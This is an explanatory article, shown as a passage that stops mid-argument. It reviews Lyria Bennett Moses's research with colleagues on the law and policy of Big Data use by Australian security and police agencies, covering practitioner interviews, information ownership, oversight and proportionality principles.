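# Lyria Bennett Moses's research on law, policy and big data in national security

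## What was the research programme, and what did Bennett Moses do in it?

Lyria Bennett Moses is an Australian legal scholar who studies how law responds to technological change. She is a professor at UNSW Sydney, where she heads the School of Law, Society and Criminology, and has degrees in law and science. According to UNSW's page *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*, her interests include the problems with treating "technology" itself as the thing to regulate.

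From 2014 to 2019, Bennett Moses studied how Australia's defence, police and intelligence agencies use Big Data and which rules should govern that use. She worked within the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre (D2D CRC), which was building data tools for those agencies. She did nearly all of this research with others, chiefly Janet Chan, also of UNSW, and Louis de Koker of La Trobe University in Melbourne.

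These works use the term "Big Data" slightly differently. In *High Level Principles*, Bennett Moses, de Koker and Logan (2019) use it for collections of data that are large, diverse or changing. They concentrate on "bulk" data sets, so a police officer asking another agency about one named suspect falls outside their scope. In *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, Chan and Bennett Moses (2016) write of Big Data "technologies", which include analytical techniques as well as data.

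### The centre

A Cooperative Research Centre is a partnership of universities, companies and public bodies that works on a practical problem, funded by a fixed-term federal grant and the partners' own contributions. The D2D CRC began in 2014 with $25 million from the government. UNSW's *New CRC to tackle big data and national security*, which announced the centre's founding, put participants' contributions at $62.5 million, while D2D CRC's *We achieved our mission*, a retrospective from the end of the centre's work, gives $70 million. The figures may differ because the first counts what partners pledged and the second what they eventually contributed.

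According to the founding announcement, the centre was to work out how the defence and national security sector could efficiently extract intelligence from big data "within a balanced privacy paradigm". This wording presupposes that the agencies will extract the intelligence, with privacy as a limit on how they do it.

D2D CRC's *R&D Programs* lists four research programmes, three of them technical: Apostle, Beat the News and Integrated Law Enforcement. Beat the News tried to forecast events such as social unrest and disease outbreaks. It drew on freely available material, including news reports, social media trends and global food prices, as Research Professional News reported in *CRC spinout creates terror warning system* (2017). Integrated Law Enforcement built investigative tools for police and public safety organisations.

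Two companies grew out of this work. Fivecast took over the output of Beat the News, and NQRY that of Integrated Law Enforcement. D2D CRC claims three commercial software products but names five, including Fivecast Insight, Fivecast Discovery and an NQRY tool for "federated search" (running one query across several databases). The centre also filed five patent applications and supported 71 doctoral students. It closed on schedule on 30 June 2019, as its chief executive, Sanjay Mazumdar, wrote in *D2D CRC #jobdone* (2019). In 2026, Fivecast was still selling open-source intelligence software from Adelaide.

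### The Law and Policy Program

The fourth programme covered law and policy. The founding announcement describes a single proposed policy project led by Chan, with Bennett Moses and Alana Maurushat as her UNSW colleagues and Deakin University's law school as partner. By the end, this had grown into a full Law and Policy Program under de Koker, shared between the law schools of La Trobe, Deakin and UNSW.

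Government users decided what the programme should study and sent their requests through the Attorney-General's Department, which led for the federal government on law and policy in this field. According to D2D CRC's *Law & Policy*, the programme produced 46 publications, including one "proof of concept" for government users, and made submissions to two official inquiries: the 2017 Independent Intelligence Review and a later review of the whole legal framework for intelligence.

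The same page names Bennett Moses as leader of four projects:

- One concerned "open source" data. In security work the phrase has nothing to do with software licences. It means information that anyone can get at, such as news or public posts on social media.
- Another covered information sharing and the National Criminal Intelligence System (NCIS), a system through which police and other agencies share criminal intelligence.
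- A third set out to design a "balanced, enabling regulatory framework" for decision-support technologies: software that analyses data for an officer, who then decides what to do. A regulatory framework in the programme's sense is wider than legislation. It takes in policies, procedures and the design of the computer systems themselves.
- The last, Project D, drew up law and policy principles for the use of Big Data, and produced the *High Level Principles* of June 2019.

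Her UNSW profile lists the same work as projects A, B2, B4 and D, but none of their titles mentions open source data. The open source project is probably B4, by elimination, which is titled "Practical perspectives on a balanced, enabling regulatory framework".

The profile's fifth item is the comparative study of Big Data and national security, which examined policy, regulation and practice in Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada. Chan led that study, but Bennett Moses had a large part in it. UNSW's older profile, *Lyria Bennett Moses*, lists her as first of three authors on the project's 2018 report on the United Kingdom, with de Koker and Danuta Mendelson, and as second of six on the comparative report, after de Koker.

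De Koker ran the programme and also led three projects. Their topics included a governance framework for the NCIS and identity proofing, which means checking that people are who they claim to be. He produced the framework for the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, and the Attorney-General's Department had asked for the work on identity proofing.

Pompeu Casanovas, a research professor at La Trobe, led the most technical of the legal projects. His team tried to automate part of legal compliance, using as a test case the rules on spent convictions, which let people stop disclosing certain offences after enough time has passed. A system that shares criminal records must identify which entries those rules protect, and against whom. Casanovas, de Koker and colleagues (2019) reported on this work in *Compliance by Design (CbD) and Compliance through Design (CtD)*, two days before the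 centre closed. Compliance by design means building legal requirements into a system so that it operates within the law. Compliance through design means using the system to support a person who still makes the decision. Bennett Moses is not one of the report's nine authors, though she borrows both ideas in her own principles.

Three project leaders were working on the NCIS at the same time: Bennett Moses on the rules for sharing, de Koker on governance, and Casanovas on automation. Bennett Moses was therefore responsible for only part of the programme's output on that system.

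### The agencies and their overseers

Australia's National Intelligence Community has ten federal bodies. Six form the older core. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation deals with threats to security, the Australian Secret Intelligence Service gathers intelligence abroad, and the Australian Signals Directorate intercepts communications. One defence agency handles imagery and mapping, another handles assessment, and the Office of National Intelligence coordinates the community. The other four combine intelligence with other work: the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the Department of Home Affairs. State police forces are outside this community, but they do much of the country's policing and hold much of the information that a national system would share.

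Two overseers matter most for this research. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official whose office was established under a 1986 Act, can inquire into whether an agency has acted lawfully and properly and has respected human rights. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security reviews the agencies' administration and spending, and any matter that a minister or either house of parliament refers to it.

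Throughout the D2D CRC's existence, the Inspector-General could oversee only the six core agencies. The committee had the same limit, except that from 2014 it could also review some of the federal police's counter-terrorism functions. The Criminal Intelligence Commission, for which the programme did much of its work on the NCIS, was therefore outside this specialist oversight system, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies generally, had jurisdiction over it.

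That changed slowly. The 2017 Independent Intelligence Review recommended extending both remits to all ten agencies. The 2019 review disagreed in part, advising against giving the Inspector-General oversight of intelligence work in the federal police and Home Affairs. The Strategist's *Still no inspector-general oversight for key Australian intelligence agencies* (2020) found that the Inspector-General still did not oversee any of the four newer members. In 2021 Parliament gave the Inspector-General oversight of two of them, but only for one type of surveillance warrant. Two broader bills lapsed. The Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025) then received assent on 4 December 2025.

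The law lets the Inspector-General oversee everything the Criminal Intelligence Commission does, but only the intelligence functions of the federal police, AUSTRAC and Home Affairs. It does not cover officers of those three agencies when they make an arrest or gather evidence for a trial. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025), the main changes start six months after assent, which puts them in force from June 2026. The D2D CRC researchers' account of the reach of oversight was accurate when written but is now out of date.

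Privacy law has changed less. The Privacy Act 1988 governs how federal agencies handle personal information, but most of the intelligence community is exempt. Shortly before the August 2026 census, the privacy regulator's page *Government agencies* (OAIC) listed the six core agencies and the Criminal Intelligence Commission among the exempt bodies. The federal police, AUSTRAC and Home Affairs are not on the list, so the Act applies to them. The Act does not cover state agencies, whose obligations come from state law.

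The exemption is older than the research programme. In *Rationale for the exemption of the intelligence and defence intelligence agencies*, the Australian Law Reform Commission records the Inspector-General's reason for it, that agencies must protect their sources, capabilities and methods. Its defenders also argued that other laws and ministerial guidelines already impose privacy duties on the agencies. Because of the exemption, a researcher cannot learn the rules for an agency such as the Security Intelligence Organisation from the Privacy Act, and has to piece them together from the agency's own legislation and guidelines, which differ from one agency to the next.

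### How independent was the programme?

The design of the Law and Policy Program had a tension in it, because the programme's role included assessing the legal, ethical and policy issues raised by Big Data tools that its own centre, the D2D CRC, was building for partner agencies. Bennett Moses and colleagues describe this arrangement openly in *High Level Principles*.

In return, the researchers got access to agencies that work in secret and rarely explain their problems to legal academics. Interviews of the kind that Chan and Bennett Moses used are hard to arrange from outside. The researchers worked directly with agencies on identity checks, data governance and information sharing, and tested drafts of their principles with them in workshops. They could also raise legal questions with the centre's engineers while the engineers were still designing the software. Chan gave this as a reason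 for the collaboration at the start, saying that computer scientists who understood the policy implications could build something the wider community would accept. UNSW has since advertised the influence on government policy and systems design that it gained through the centre as a competitive advantage.

Government involvement is more likely to have limited the questions the research asked than to have biased its answers. Government users set the agenda, and the official titles of three of Bennett Moses's four projects promise an "enabling" framework, which suggests a preference for using big data. Researchers who start from that aim can still conclude that a particular practice goes too far, but they are less likely to ask whether police should have the capability at all. The commissions also shaped *High Level Principles*, which admits that it has no normative justification for concentrating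 on bulk data and does so to match the scope of the centre's projects. The paper also warns that its principles cover only the topics its authors had the opportunity to explore.

Commercial interest pulled in the same direction. Beat the News was building a product from publicly available data, whose legal treatment Bennett Moses was studying in her open source project. Mazumdar was a founding director of both spin-out companies, and the centre's chief technology officer, Brenton Cooper, became chief executive of Fivecast. When the lawyers took their concerns to management, they were talking to people with software to sell. The centre's chairman, Tim Scully, wrote in D2D CRC's *The end is never the end* that the partner agencies "underpin every project", and he praised the Law and Policy Program for recommending solutions to problems of information sharing and data governance. He was writing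 as a satisfied client would, and his praise is weak evidence for or against the quality of the legal work.

The principles are some evidence that the lawyers stayed independent. They would allow agencies to process personal information only where this is reasonably necessary for a defined and legitimate purpose, a test that some tools could fail. Under the principles, government buyers should also scrutinise contract terms and intellectual property rights that restrict transparency, which does not favour companies selling software to the police.

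*High Level Principles* also carries several disclaimers. Neither the Australian government nor any participating agency had adopted the principles. The text gives the opinions of its three authors, which other researchers in the programme may not share. Agencies and civil society groups commented on drafts, but the authors did not accept every suggestion, and they state that taking part did not amount to endorsement. These disclaimers allowed an agency to send people to a workshop without committing itself to the result, and allowed the authors to reject its advice. They do not cover the choice of topics, which government users had made earlier.

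## What did practitioners say about big data and about sharing information?

The Law and Policy Program had access to security agencies, so its researchers could ask staff there what they thought Big Data was for. *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, by Chan and Bennett Moses (online 2016, print 2017), draws on 31 interviews with 38 people. Nineteen came from operational organisations, such as police forces and intelligence agencies, seven from technical organisations and twelve from policy organisations, including oversight agencies. The researchers recorded 24 of the interviews and relied on notes for the rest. The 2018 report on Australia also draws on interviews from the programme.

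The sample was not random, because government agencies and the centre's partners helped to find the participants. Most of those from operational organisations were managers or more senior, despite the researchers' requests. Interviews like these can show which views exist inside the agencies and how people reason about them, but not how common a view is. Comparisons between the groups are also unreliable, because the technical group had only seven people.

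### Old habits and new tools

Chan and Bennett Moses organised the study around technological frames, meaning the assumptions, expectations and knowledge through which a group understands a technology. Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash, who study how organisations adopt technology, set out this version of the concept in 1994. They found that a new system tends to disappoint when its designers and users have different frames. Chan had found such a difference in police work in 2001. Officers expected new information technology to make their jobs easier, while its designers wanted the force to use information in more sophisticated ways.

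Two ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu help to explain where frames come from. A field is an area of social life, here the production of security, in which people and organisations compete for power, resources and standing. Habitus means the dispositions that people acquire from family, schooling and working life, which make some ways of acting seem natural. A detective who has spent twenty years building cases against suspects will probably see a new database as a tool for doing the same. Chan and Bennett Moses treat the technological frame as one part of habitus, which suggests that agencies will fit new software into the work they already do.

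### What the agencies wanted

The interviews mostly supported this. When the researchers asked operational participants what they used data for, nine named investigation, arrest or prosecution, and six named preventing incidents or reducing risk. Only one named identifying trends. Even forward-looking work mostly concerned particular people and what they might do. One officer explained that the agency prosecutes where it can and otherwise considers a control order, preventive detention or some other way to disrupt a plan. Almost all participants wanted data that identified people, so removing names to protect privacy would defeat the agency's purpose in using it.

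The participants disagreed about what Big Data was. They most often mentioned volume, but nearly a quarter meant joining data from separate sources. One officer called the agencies' own holdings "Little Data". The officer said that passport, licensing and travel records mean little on their own but together can build "a pretty good picture about somebody". Five of the seven technical participants regarded "Big Data" as a marketing term. More than half of the security agents said they were not using Big Data as they defined it, so their answers are mainly evidence of what they expected.

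Most practitioners expected better search, and very little of what they wanted needed a technological breakthrough. One complained that there was no "POOGLE", a police Google that would search every data set for a name. Others wanted faster access, data on mobile devices, or software that would sort a thousand pieces of information by priority.

Developers were more likely to talk about prediction. Four of the seven technical participants, and three of the twelve from policy organisations, said Big Data could make policing proactive or preventive. Analysts would look for signs of trouble and send officers before anything happened. Bennett Moses and Chan examined this approach in separate articles on predictive policing.

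The distinction between analysing individuals and analysing trends is more accurate than the one between search and prediction. One operational participant hoped to extract a pattern from the past behaviour of terrorist suspects and run it across every system to find unknown targets. This is prediction, but it produces a list of people to investigate. An agency that wants to analyse individuals but buys software designed to analyse trends may leave it unused, or apply it to investigations for which nobody has tested it.

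One intelligence officer did describe a fundamental change. The officer's agency worked by "joining the dots", and opened a source of data only when a lead gave it a reason to. Under a Big Data model, it would have all the data all the time and search constantly for patterns and anomalies. This change matters for lawyers because officers would no longer need a reason before looking at data.

Users and developers could also differ over automation. A technologist recalled that in the organisation's first three or four years, users most often asked for some version of a "find terrorist" button. The technologist feared that people without technical training would expect software to do their jobs, and that vendors would encourage them. Several operational participants, however, insisted that a person must evaluate the results. Chan and Bennett Moses suggest that expectations may have become more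 realistic over time, and they worry more about the disagreement over how to do policing. The evidence for this change is thin, since it rests on comparing one person's memory of early customers with interviews of mostly senior staff.

A 2015 study they cite supports their broader finding that agencies use new tools for old purposes. In it, Carrie Sanders and colleagues found that analytic technology in six Canadian police services mostly supported traditional policing.

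### Which risks they saw

Participants most often named privacy, misuse of data and misplaced trust in technology as risks, but their answers varied with their employer. Only two of the nineteen operational participants mentioned misuse; as a group, they worried more about information overload, political trouble and loss of public trust. An agency could suffer for ignoring a warning in its own data, using data the public did not know it had, or pursuing an innocent person. One operational participant thought the real question was the risk of not using Big Data.

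Only one of the 38 participants, from a policy organisation, named discrimination as a risk. This surprised Chan and Bennett Moses, since scholars had written about how data analysis can discriminate. But the researchers asked participants to come up with risks themselves, so someone who left out discrimination might still have taken it seriously if asked about it. Some participants also listed minorities and marginalised people among those whom Big Data might harm. The result suggests that participants did not readily think of discrimination, which is still worrying because, as a group, they build, use and oversee the tools.

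Chan and Bennett Moses acknowledge that their study leaves out the general public, although they did interview officers of civil society organisations. They still conclude that the community should take a more active part in governing Big Data, because they fear that people will otherwise come to take it for granted, as the British did with surveillance cameras. The interviews support part of this argument. If professionals disagree about what the technology is for and what could go wrong, that is a reason not to leave the decision to any one group of them. The interviews can't show what the public knows or wants, and Chan and Bennett Moses rely on other research for the claim that people don't clearly understand the risks.

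### Who owns a shared record?

Searching many databases at once raises the question of who is responsible for a record that several agencies can read. Bennett Moses studied this question in her project on information sharing and the NCIS. The Australian Crime Commission began the NCIS pilot in 2015. It later merged with CrimTrac, which ran national police data systems, to form the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC). According to iTnews' *National real-time intelligence sharing system edges closer*, the new system would replace an intelligence database from 1984. The planned shared platform would control access and apply automated rules, based on a user's agency, rank and security clearance.

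*Who Owns Information?* (Bennett Moses 2020) combined a survey of legislation with new interviews. Sarah Logan interviewed 31 current and former staff of ACIC and its partners, including police forces, the immigration department and the tax office, in April and May 2017. ACIC helped recruit participants, and the researchers needed specific approval to publish quotations from many of them. The quotations may therefore be blander than the full transcripts, but this should not affect the counts.

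Twenty participants said the owner of information was the single agency that had collected, created or bought it. Four said every agency that had obtained it was an owner, and seven used different words for the two kinds of agency, such as "owner" and "custodian". Participants also disagreed about what ownership involved. Seven associated it with control over how others use the information, ten with responsibility for looking after it, and nine with both.

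Participants also disagreed about who owned data stored in the cloud. Eight thought the service provider owned whatever an agency uploaded, while eleven thought the agency still did. One compared the cloud to a rented storage unit, whose landlord has no right to the contents. Another thought the IT companies ultimately owned the data because "nine-tenths of the law is possession". Many said data on the NCIS belonged to the agency that uploaded it, but one believed the Constitution gave it to the Commonwealth, and another called it "everybody's data".

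Some of this variety probably arose because the interviewers introduced the word "ownership" themselves. Bennett Moses chose it because important government documents describe agencies as owning data. But officials can disagree about what an abstract word means and still share records without difficulty. Her evidence from the statutes is a stronger sign of a real problem than her evidence from the interviews.

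### Why the law is confusing, and what she would change

Under Australia's general law, nobody owns information. In a 1943 High Court case, Chief Justice Latham held that knowledge may be valuable but is not property. Property usually has one holder at a time, whereas an agency that sends a file to another agency still has the file. In a 2011 tax case, the Federal Court distinguished data, which was not property, from the discs that stored it, which were.

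Legislation often does not make this distinction. Laws on privacy, archives, freedom of information, evidence and policing give powers and duties to whichever body "possesses", "holds" or "controls" information, or has "custody" of it. Bennett Moses and her research assistant, Leah Grolman, searched federal, state and territory law for such terms and sorted them into eight groups. One group consisted entirely of combinations of terms. A Queensland privacy law, for example, defines "control" partly in terms of possession, then pairs it with "possession" again.

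Courts can define each term, but its meaning may differ between statutes. In criminal law, a person can possess inside information by being aware of it, but possesses child abuse material only after consciously downloading or saving it. An officer who must comply with several privacy, archive and police Acts can't safely assume that a term means the same thing in each.

Bennett Moses would replace this vocabulary with four terms, or synonyms of them:

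- An agency *has access to* information when it is entitled to see it, even if it never looks.
- It *processes* information when it obtains, creates, views or uses it. Duties of secrecy would apply at this point.
- It has *control* when it can add to, change, copy or destroy the information within legal limits. By default, control would lie with the agency that first created or obtained it. This agency could be responsible for archiving and for freedom of information requests.
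- It has *possession* only of a physical thing that stores information, such as a server, and would be responsible for keeping that thing secure.

Suppose Victoria Police puts a record on a shared platform hosted on a contractor's servers. Victoria Police controls the record, the contractor possesses the servers, and every force on the platform has access. When a Queensland detective opens the record, the Queensland police process it and must keep it confidential. If the detective then writes an intelligence report based on it, the Queensland police control the report but not the original record.

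The choice of term affects how willing agencies are to share. In the Australian Capital Territory, an agency can have freedom of information duties over records merely because it is entitled to access them. Another jurisdiction might then refuse to give the territory's agencies access, fearing they would have to release its records. Bennett Moses suggests sending freedom of information requests to whoever controls the records instead.

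Her proposal seems to conflict with the official view of information as a "national asset", which treats agencies' sense of ownership as an obstacle. She answers that somebody must still secure, correct and archive each record, and most of her interviewees thought assigning information to particular agencies helped sharing. She also doubts that the federal government's 2019 plans for data-sharing legislation would solve the problem. The plans excluded sharing for law enforcement and national security, and they added another term, "data custodian".

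Control is the hardest of the four terms to apply to a shared platform. The operator may also be technically able to change or delete records, in which case two bodies fit the definition and only the default rule determines which one has control. Bennett Moses presents the scheme as a first step towards clarity and accepts that other settings may need further terms.

### Rules as a substitute for personal trust

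Earlier researchers had identified several barriers to sharing information between agencies: legal and policy limits, rivalry and mistrust, and technology. In *Rules in information sharing for security*, Chan, Logan and Bennett Moses (2020) use an Australian case study to argue that law, culture and technology are intertwined. They adapt the criminologist Richard Ericson's work on the different contexts in which people follow rules. In the abstract, they describe rules as a system of trust that agencies depend on when they share or withhold information. For example, an officer who doesn't know a colleague in another force might still hand over a file if rules limit what the colleague can do with it.

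If they are right, better statutory language will have a limited effect by itself. Bennett Moses accepts this in *Who Owns Information?*, where she calls legal clarity necessary but not sufficient for efficient and appropriate sharing. One of her interviewees said that staff would happily share if the government told them they could. She points out that people may see legislation as a barrier even where it is not one. Clearer drafting would help, but staff used to secrecy might read even a clear rule cautiously.

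### What became of the NCIS

The pilot grew into Australia's core system for sharing police information and intelligence. Police and other partners began using it in active operations in March 2021. In April 2022, ACIC expected all eight police agencies to be using it by the end of the year, according to iTnews' *More cops to start using national real-time criminal intelligence system* (2022). Full integration took longer, and the Northern Territory's police were due to finish connecting their systems by October 2026, according to ACIC's *Section 4*, part of a report on 2024–25.

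Users searched the system 50.4 million times in 2024–25. ACIC's later *National policing data and intelligence* reports more than 68 million searches in twelve months by over 55,000 users. By then the system also had richer data from all police agencies and the Department of Defence.

The result looks much like the police Google that the operational participant had wanted. ACIC advertises it as "The national picture. One search." In one of ACIC's examples, Tasmanian police resolved a missing person case when they found records in another jurisdiction showing that the person had died. In another, Queensland investigators preparing to execute a search warrant learned that the person concerned had faced a terrorism charge in another state. These examples fit Chan and Bennett Moses's finding that officers wanted data mainly to learn about particular people, although agencies tend to publicise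 their successes.

The system's growth is harder to reconcile with the claim that sharing requires clear statutory language. ACIC describes technical integration in an order the jurisdictions agreed on, and mentions no change in legal terms. Unless legislatures have since simplified those terms, police have shared information on a very large scale under the old ones. But the number of searches doesn't show whether officers had good reason to search, or whether they know which agency must correct a mistaken record.

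### Do later interviews agree?

Miah Hammond-Errey's *Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing* (2023) is a useful comparison. For doctoral research at Deakin University between 2017 and 2021, she interviewed 47 people, mostly leaders, practitioners and technologists from all ten agencies of the National Intelligence Community. The D2D CRC partly funded her work, so it is not a fully independent check. Her sample also left out the state police forces, which were central to the NCIS research.

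Her participants agreed that sharing was difficult but emphasised different reasons. Some agencies still exchanged printed paper or discs, and staff could not email or hold video calls across the whole community. The six older agencies worked mostly at the Secret and Top Secret levels and the four newer ones at a lower classification, and their systems were designed to make transfers between levels difficult. New statutory terms would not remove those obstacles, so the finding better fits Chan and colleagues' argument that law, culture and technology work together.

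Hammond-Errey also describes a more dramatic change than Chan and Bennett Moses found. She argues that intelligence is, or should be, at a "tipping point", whereas most operational participants in their study expected better tools for familiar work. This may be because her research was later and focused on intelligence agencies, where Chan and Bennett Moses also found their one advocate of a new model. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, complained in *Book Review* that her 2024 book on the research gave too few specifics about the transformation. But he praised her definition of big data as a capacity to search, combine and cross-reference large data sets, which is close to what many operational participants in the earlier study had in mind.

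The two studies are hard to compare on discrimination. In *Big data, emerging technologies and the characteristics of 'good intelligence'*, Hammond-Errey lists being unbiased among the qualities of good intelligence, and in *Ethics and Bias*, a chapter of her book, she reports that practitioners saw notable ethical issues in big data. Neither finding contradicts the earlier result that only one of 38 participants named discrimination, because an analyst can value unbiased judgement without having considered whether a data set treats some groups unfairly.

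## What rules and oversight did the research recommend?

The team that compared Big Data policy in Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada published its reports in June 2018. The report on Australia was already becoming dated, because it drew on interviews from 2015 and described the law as of 31 March 2016. Australian Lawyers for Human Rights' *Comprehensive review of the legal framework governing the National Intelligence Community* (2018), a submission to the government's review of intelligence law, summarises many of the Australian report's findings and cites them by page. The lawyers wanted tighter security laws and may have left out findings that did not help their case.

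The researchers reported a generally strong privacy culture in the intelligence agencies but little legal guidance. Because of the Privacy Act exemption, staff relied on internal manuals, and they sometimes misunderstood the legislation. One interviewee described "a lot of folklore and myth" about what the law allowed, and thought the real limits were often looser than people believed. The law set a low threshold for access to personal data and did not specify what agencies could do with it afterwards.

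The researchers' main recommendation was to create a public test, which analysts would have to apply, for weighing the security purpose of assessing someone as a threat against the harm to that person. Such an assessment can damage a person's reputation, business or legal position, but the researchers found no such test. They also wanted all security and law enforcement agencies to assess proportionality under the same general framework, which decision-makers at different levels could adapt. The relevant factors included why an agency was collecting the data, how serious the issue was and whether a less intrusive method would do. Privacy guidelines for the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and some other agencies already contained a proportionality test, so this proposal would have extended an existing practice.

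### Secret operations and public rules

A public test would reveal something about how agencies reason. In *Open Secrets* (2017), Bennett Moses and de Koker had already considered how much agencies should disclose, and Bennett Moses and colleagues restated the position in *High Level Principles* (2019).

The researchers distinguish an operation from the rules that govern it. An agency may need to hide its investigative techniques or its ways of analysing data, because a target who knew them could avoid detection. A target learns much less from reading a statute that lets police obtain travel records and sets the conditions for doing so. The agency's powers, the reasons for them and the rules on their use should therefore be clear to the public, who can debate them, and to anyone a decision might harm.

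The meaning of the rules should be public too. Bennett Moses and colleagues say that secretly interpreting a law in a way that departs from its ordinary meaning makes the law unpredictable. Suppose a statute lets an agency collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the agency's lawyers privately decide that everyone's telephone records are relevant. A citizen who read the statute would misunderstand the agency's power.

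Under the principles, agencies must be able to account for each decision to keep information secret. Their systems should record who looked at which data, so that auditors and independent overseers can check what the public cannot see. Overseers need enough money and technical expertise to do this, and their work needs to be backed by sanctions.

The boundary is hardest to draw around analysis. If an agency keeps secret the patterns its software looks for, the public may know that it can run such searches but not which behaviour draws its attention to a person. Only overseers could then find out whether the software unfairly singles out a particular group.

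### The eight principles

*High Level Principles* gives standards for judging laws and data systems, and its authors stress that they are not proposing a new set of rules. There are eight:

- *Justification*: agencies should process and keep personal information only where this is reasonably necessary for a legitimate objective.
- *Proportionality*: this applies from collection to erasure. The risk to a person depends partly on whether the data describe a suspect, a victim or a witness.
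- *Clarity, consistency and predictability*: laws should use the same terms in the same way, and should not require what they also prohibit.
- *Integrity and reliability*: where data or techniques are poor, decisions about keeping or using them should take this into account.
- *Security*: only authorised and trained staff should have access, and they should have a way to report concerns.
- *Accountability and explainability*: people should remain responsible for decisions that seriously harm someone, and should understand where the data came from and how the analysis might be biased.
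- *Review*: agencies and outside bodies should examine systems at the start, at regular intervals, and whenever a specific risk or evidence of abuse appears.
- *Transparency*: the rules should be open, with secrecy for operations only where reasonably necessary.

An agency could provide explainability by testing an opaque system's inputs and outputs, including for particular biases, even if no person can follow the software's every step. Review should also produce evidence that a system delivers the results its buyers wanted.

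The authors wrote for policy agencies responsible for legislation, people who specify and buy data systems, and civil society groups that want to defend or criticise the rules. They did not write mainly for data analysts, whom they expect to obey the law and use systems as designed. For this reason, they say the principles are directed at the regulatory framework and are not ethical guidelines for individual conduct.

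That choice does not close the gap that the 2018 report identified. An analyst with an ambiguous file still has no public test to apply unless a legislature or agency writes one.

### How the proportionality test works

The principles do contain a test from which someone could write it. Danuta Mendelson contributed the discussion of proportionality, which draws on decisions of the High Court of Australia. The test has four steps:

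1. *Purpose*: does the measure pursue a legitimate and specific objective, important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. *Suitability*: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. *Necessity*: could the agency achieve the same purpose by another reasonably practicable means that would do less damage to the right?
4. *Balance*: is the importance of the purpose adequate to the extent of the restriction?

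In a hypothetical case, police want five years of every traveller's records to find people who fought for a terrorist group abroad. The objective is specific and serious, and travel records are clearly relevant to it. Necessity is harder to show, because police might manage with records for a few routes, or with a system that only a small team could search.

Bennett Moses and colleagues mention both kinds of alternative, narrower collection and restricted access. They say that a measure is unnecessary "if, and only if" the alternatives are "identical in their effects" to it. They presumably mean identical effects on the objective. If the test is read literally, no measure could fail it, because a less intrusive alternative must have a different effect on somebody's privacy.

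Even then, the necessity step can rule out very little. Suppose the full set of records would identify ten fighters, while records for a few routes would identify nine and leave out 95% of travellers. The full collection passes because the narrower one would miss a fighter. An agency can nearly always argue this way about bulk data, since nobody knows in advance which record will matter. The step does exclude intrusion that brings no benefit, such as letting two thousand officers search a database that only fifty need.

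There is a case for being this strict. If a slightly less effective alternative could rule out a measure, whoever applied the necessity step would already be deciding how much security to give up for privacy. The test leaves that decision to the balancing step, where someone must ask whether catching the tenth fighter justifies holding the other travellers' records. But the authors say that balancing does not include "determining policy or fiscal choices", and they give no scale for the comparison, so an agency that rates its purpose highly enough could justify a great deal of intrusion on privacy.

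Much therefore depends on how precisely the agency states its purpose. Australian Lawyers for Human Rights quote the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation calling national security "a very elusive definition" that changes with the threats of the time. If an agency gives "national security" as its objective, nobody can say whether a narrower measure would achieve it. A more specific objective, such as "finding people who fought for this group", would at least let people compare the two measures.

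### Two groups that wanted firmer limits

The Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaign group, refused to endorse an earlier draft of the principles or let the researchers use its name to promote them. Its comments, *High level principles informing policy on the use of Big Data analytics*, appear to date from October 2016. The draft covered the techniques of Big Data "analytics", whereas the final version covers large collections of data and everything agencies do with them.

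The group thought the wording was loose enough to justify almost any practice. It also thought Australian privacy law was so weak that principles which took the law as given would make mass surveillance look legitimate. Its detailed requests can be compared with the final text:

| Draft | What the Foundation wanted | Final text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality must "inform and guide" the handling of data | The handling of data must be proportionate | It "must be proportionate" |
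| The test starts from a statutory purpose | A legitimate purpose, since a statute may itself be unjustified | A "legitimate specific objective" |
| No mention of enforcement | Resources, expertise and penalties | Resources, technical expertise and sanctions |
| Operational secrecy "where necessary" | Independent review of decisions to withhold information | Secrecy where "reasonably necessary", with accountability for the decision |
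| No ban on mass collection | A statement that undifferentiated mass collection is never proportionate | No such statement |
| No rule on prior approval | Approval by a court or other independent body before collection | No such rule |

The first four changes are close enough to the requests that the comments probably had some effect, though the authors do not say whose suggestions they accepted. The Foundation did not get the two changes that would have restricted agencies most. Its position on mass collection relied on European case law, including *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice on the retention of communications data. The Australian test has no such fixed limit, and the "identical in their effects" condition makes it easier for bulk collection to reach the balancing step.

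The human rights lawyers were more supportive of the research. They called their own framework "very similar" to the proportionality approach in the 2018 report, but argued that human rights law would give that approach a theoretical basis and clearer guidance on weighing competing interests. They adopted six principles from John von Doussa, a former human rights commissioner. The first is that some rights, such as freedom from torture, can never be balanced against other interests. Others require independent courts, regular independent review of counter-terrorism laws, and a chance for people to challenge decisions that affect their rights.

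The lawyers also wanted governments to produce evidence that a security law infringed rights as little as possible, instead of merely asserting it. This would change the outcome in cases where nobody knows whether narrower collection would work equally well. The agency gets the benefit of the doubt in those cases under a strict reading of the necessity step, but the lawyers' approach would require it to show that it needed the broader collection.

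### The principles applied to face matching

Bennett Moses asked for evidence of this kind three months after the principles appeared. The government had introduced a bill to let the Department of Home Affairs run a national system for matching photographs of faces, including those on driver licences. One service would verify a person's claimed identity, and another would let police and other agencies identify an unknown person from their face.

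*Review of the Identity-matching Services Bill 2019* (Churches, Zalnieriute and Bennett Moses, 2019) was a September 2019 response from the Allens Hub, the UNSW research centre on technology and law that Bennett Moses directed. It included the principles as an appendix.

The authors first questioned whether the verification service suited its purpose. The government had justified it by the cost of identity crime, estimated at more than $2.2 billion a year. But in the survey behind that argument, 29.7% of misuse involved buying something, and the government had not explained how face matching would stop a thief from using stolen credit card details. They also asked what was wrong with existing identity checks, such as Australia Post's.

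They also argued, less convincingly, that the affected group was small, because 8.5% of the survey's 9,956 respondents had experienced misuse of their information in the previous year and most of those had lost no more than $1,000. If the respondents resembled the population, that is about one Australian in twelve each year.

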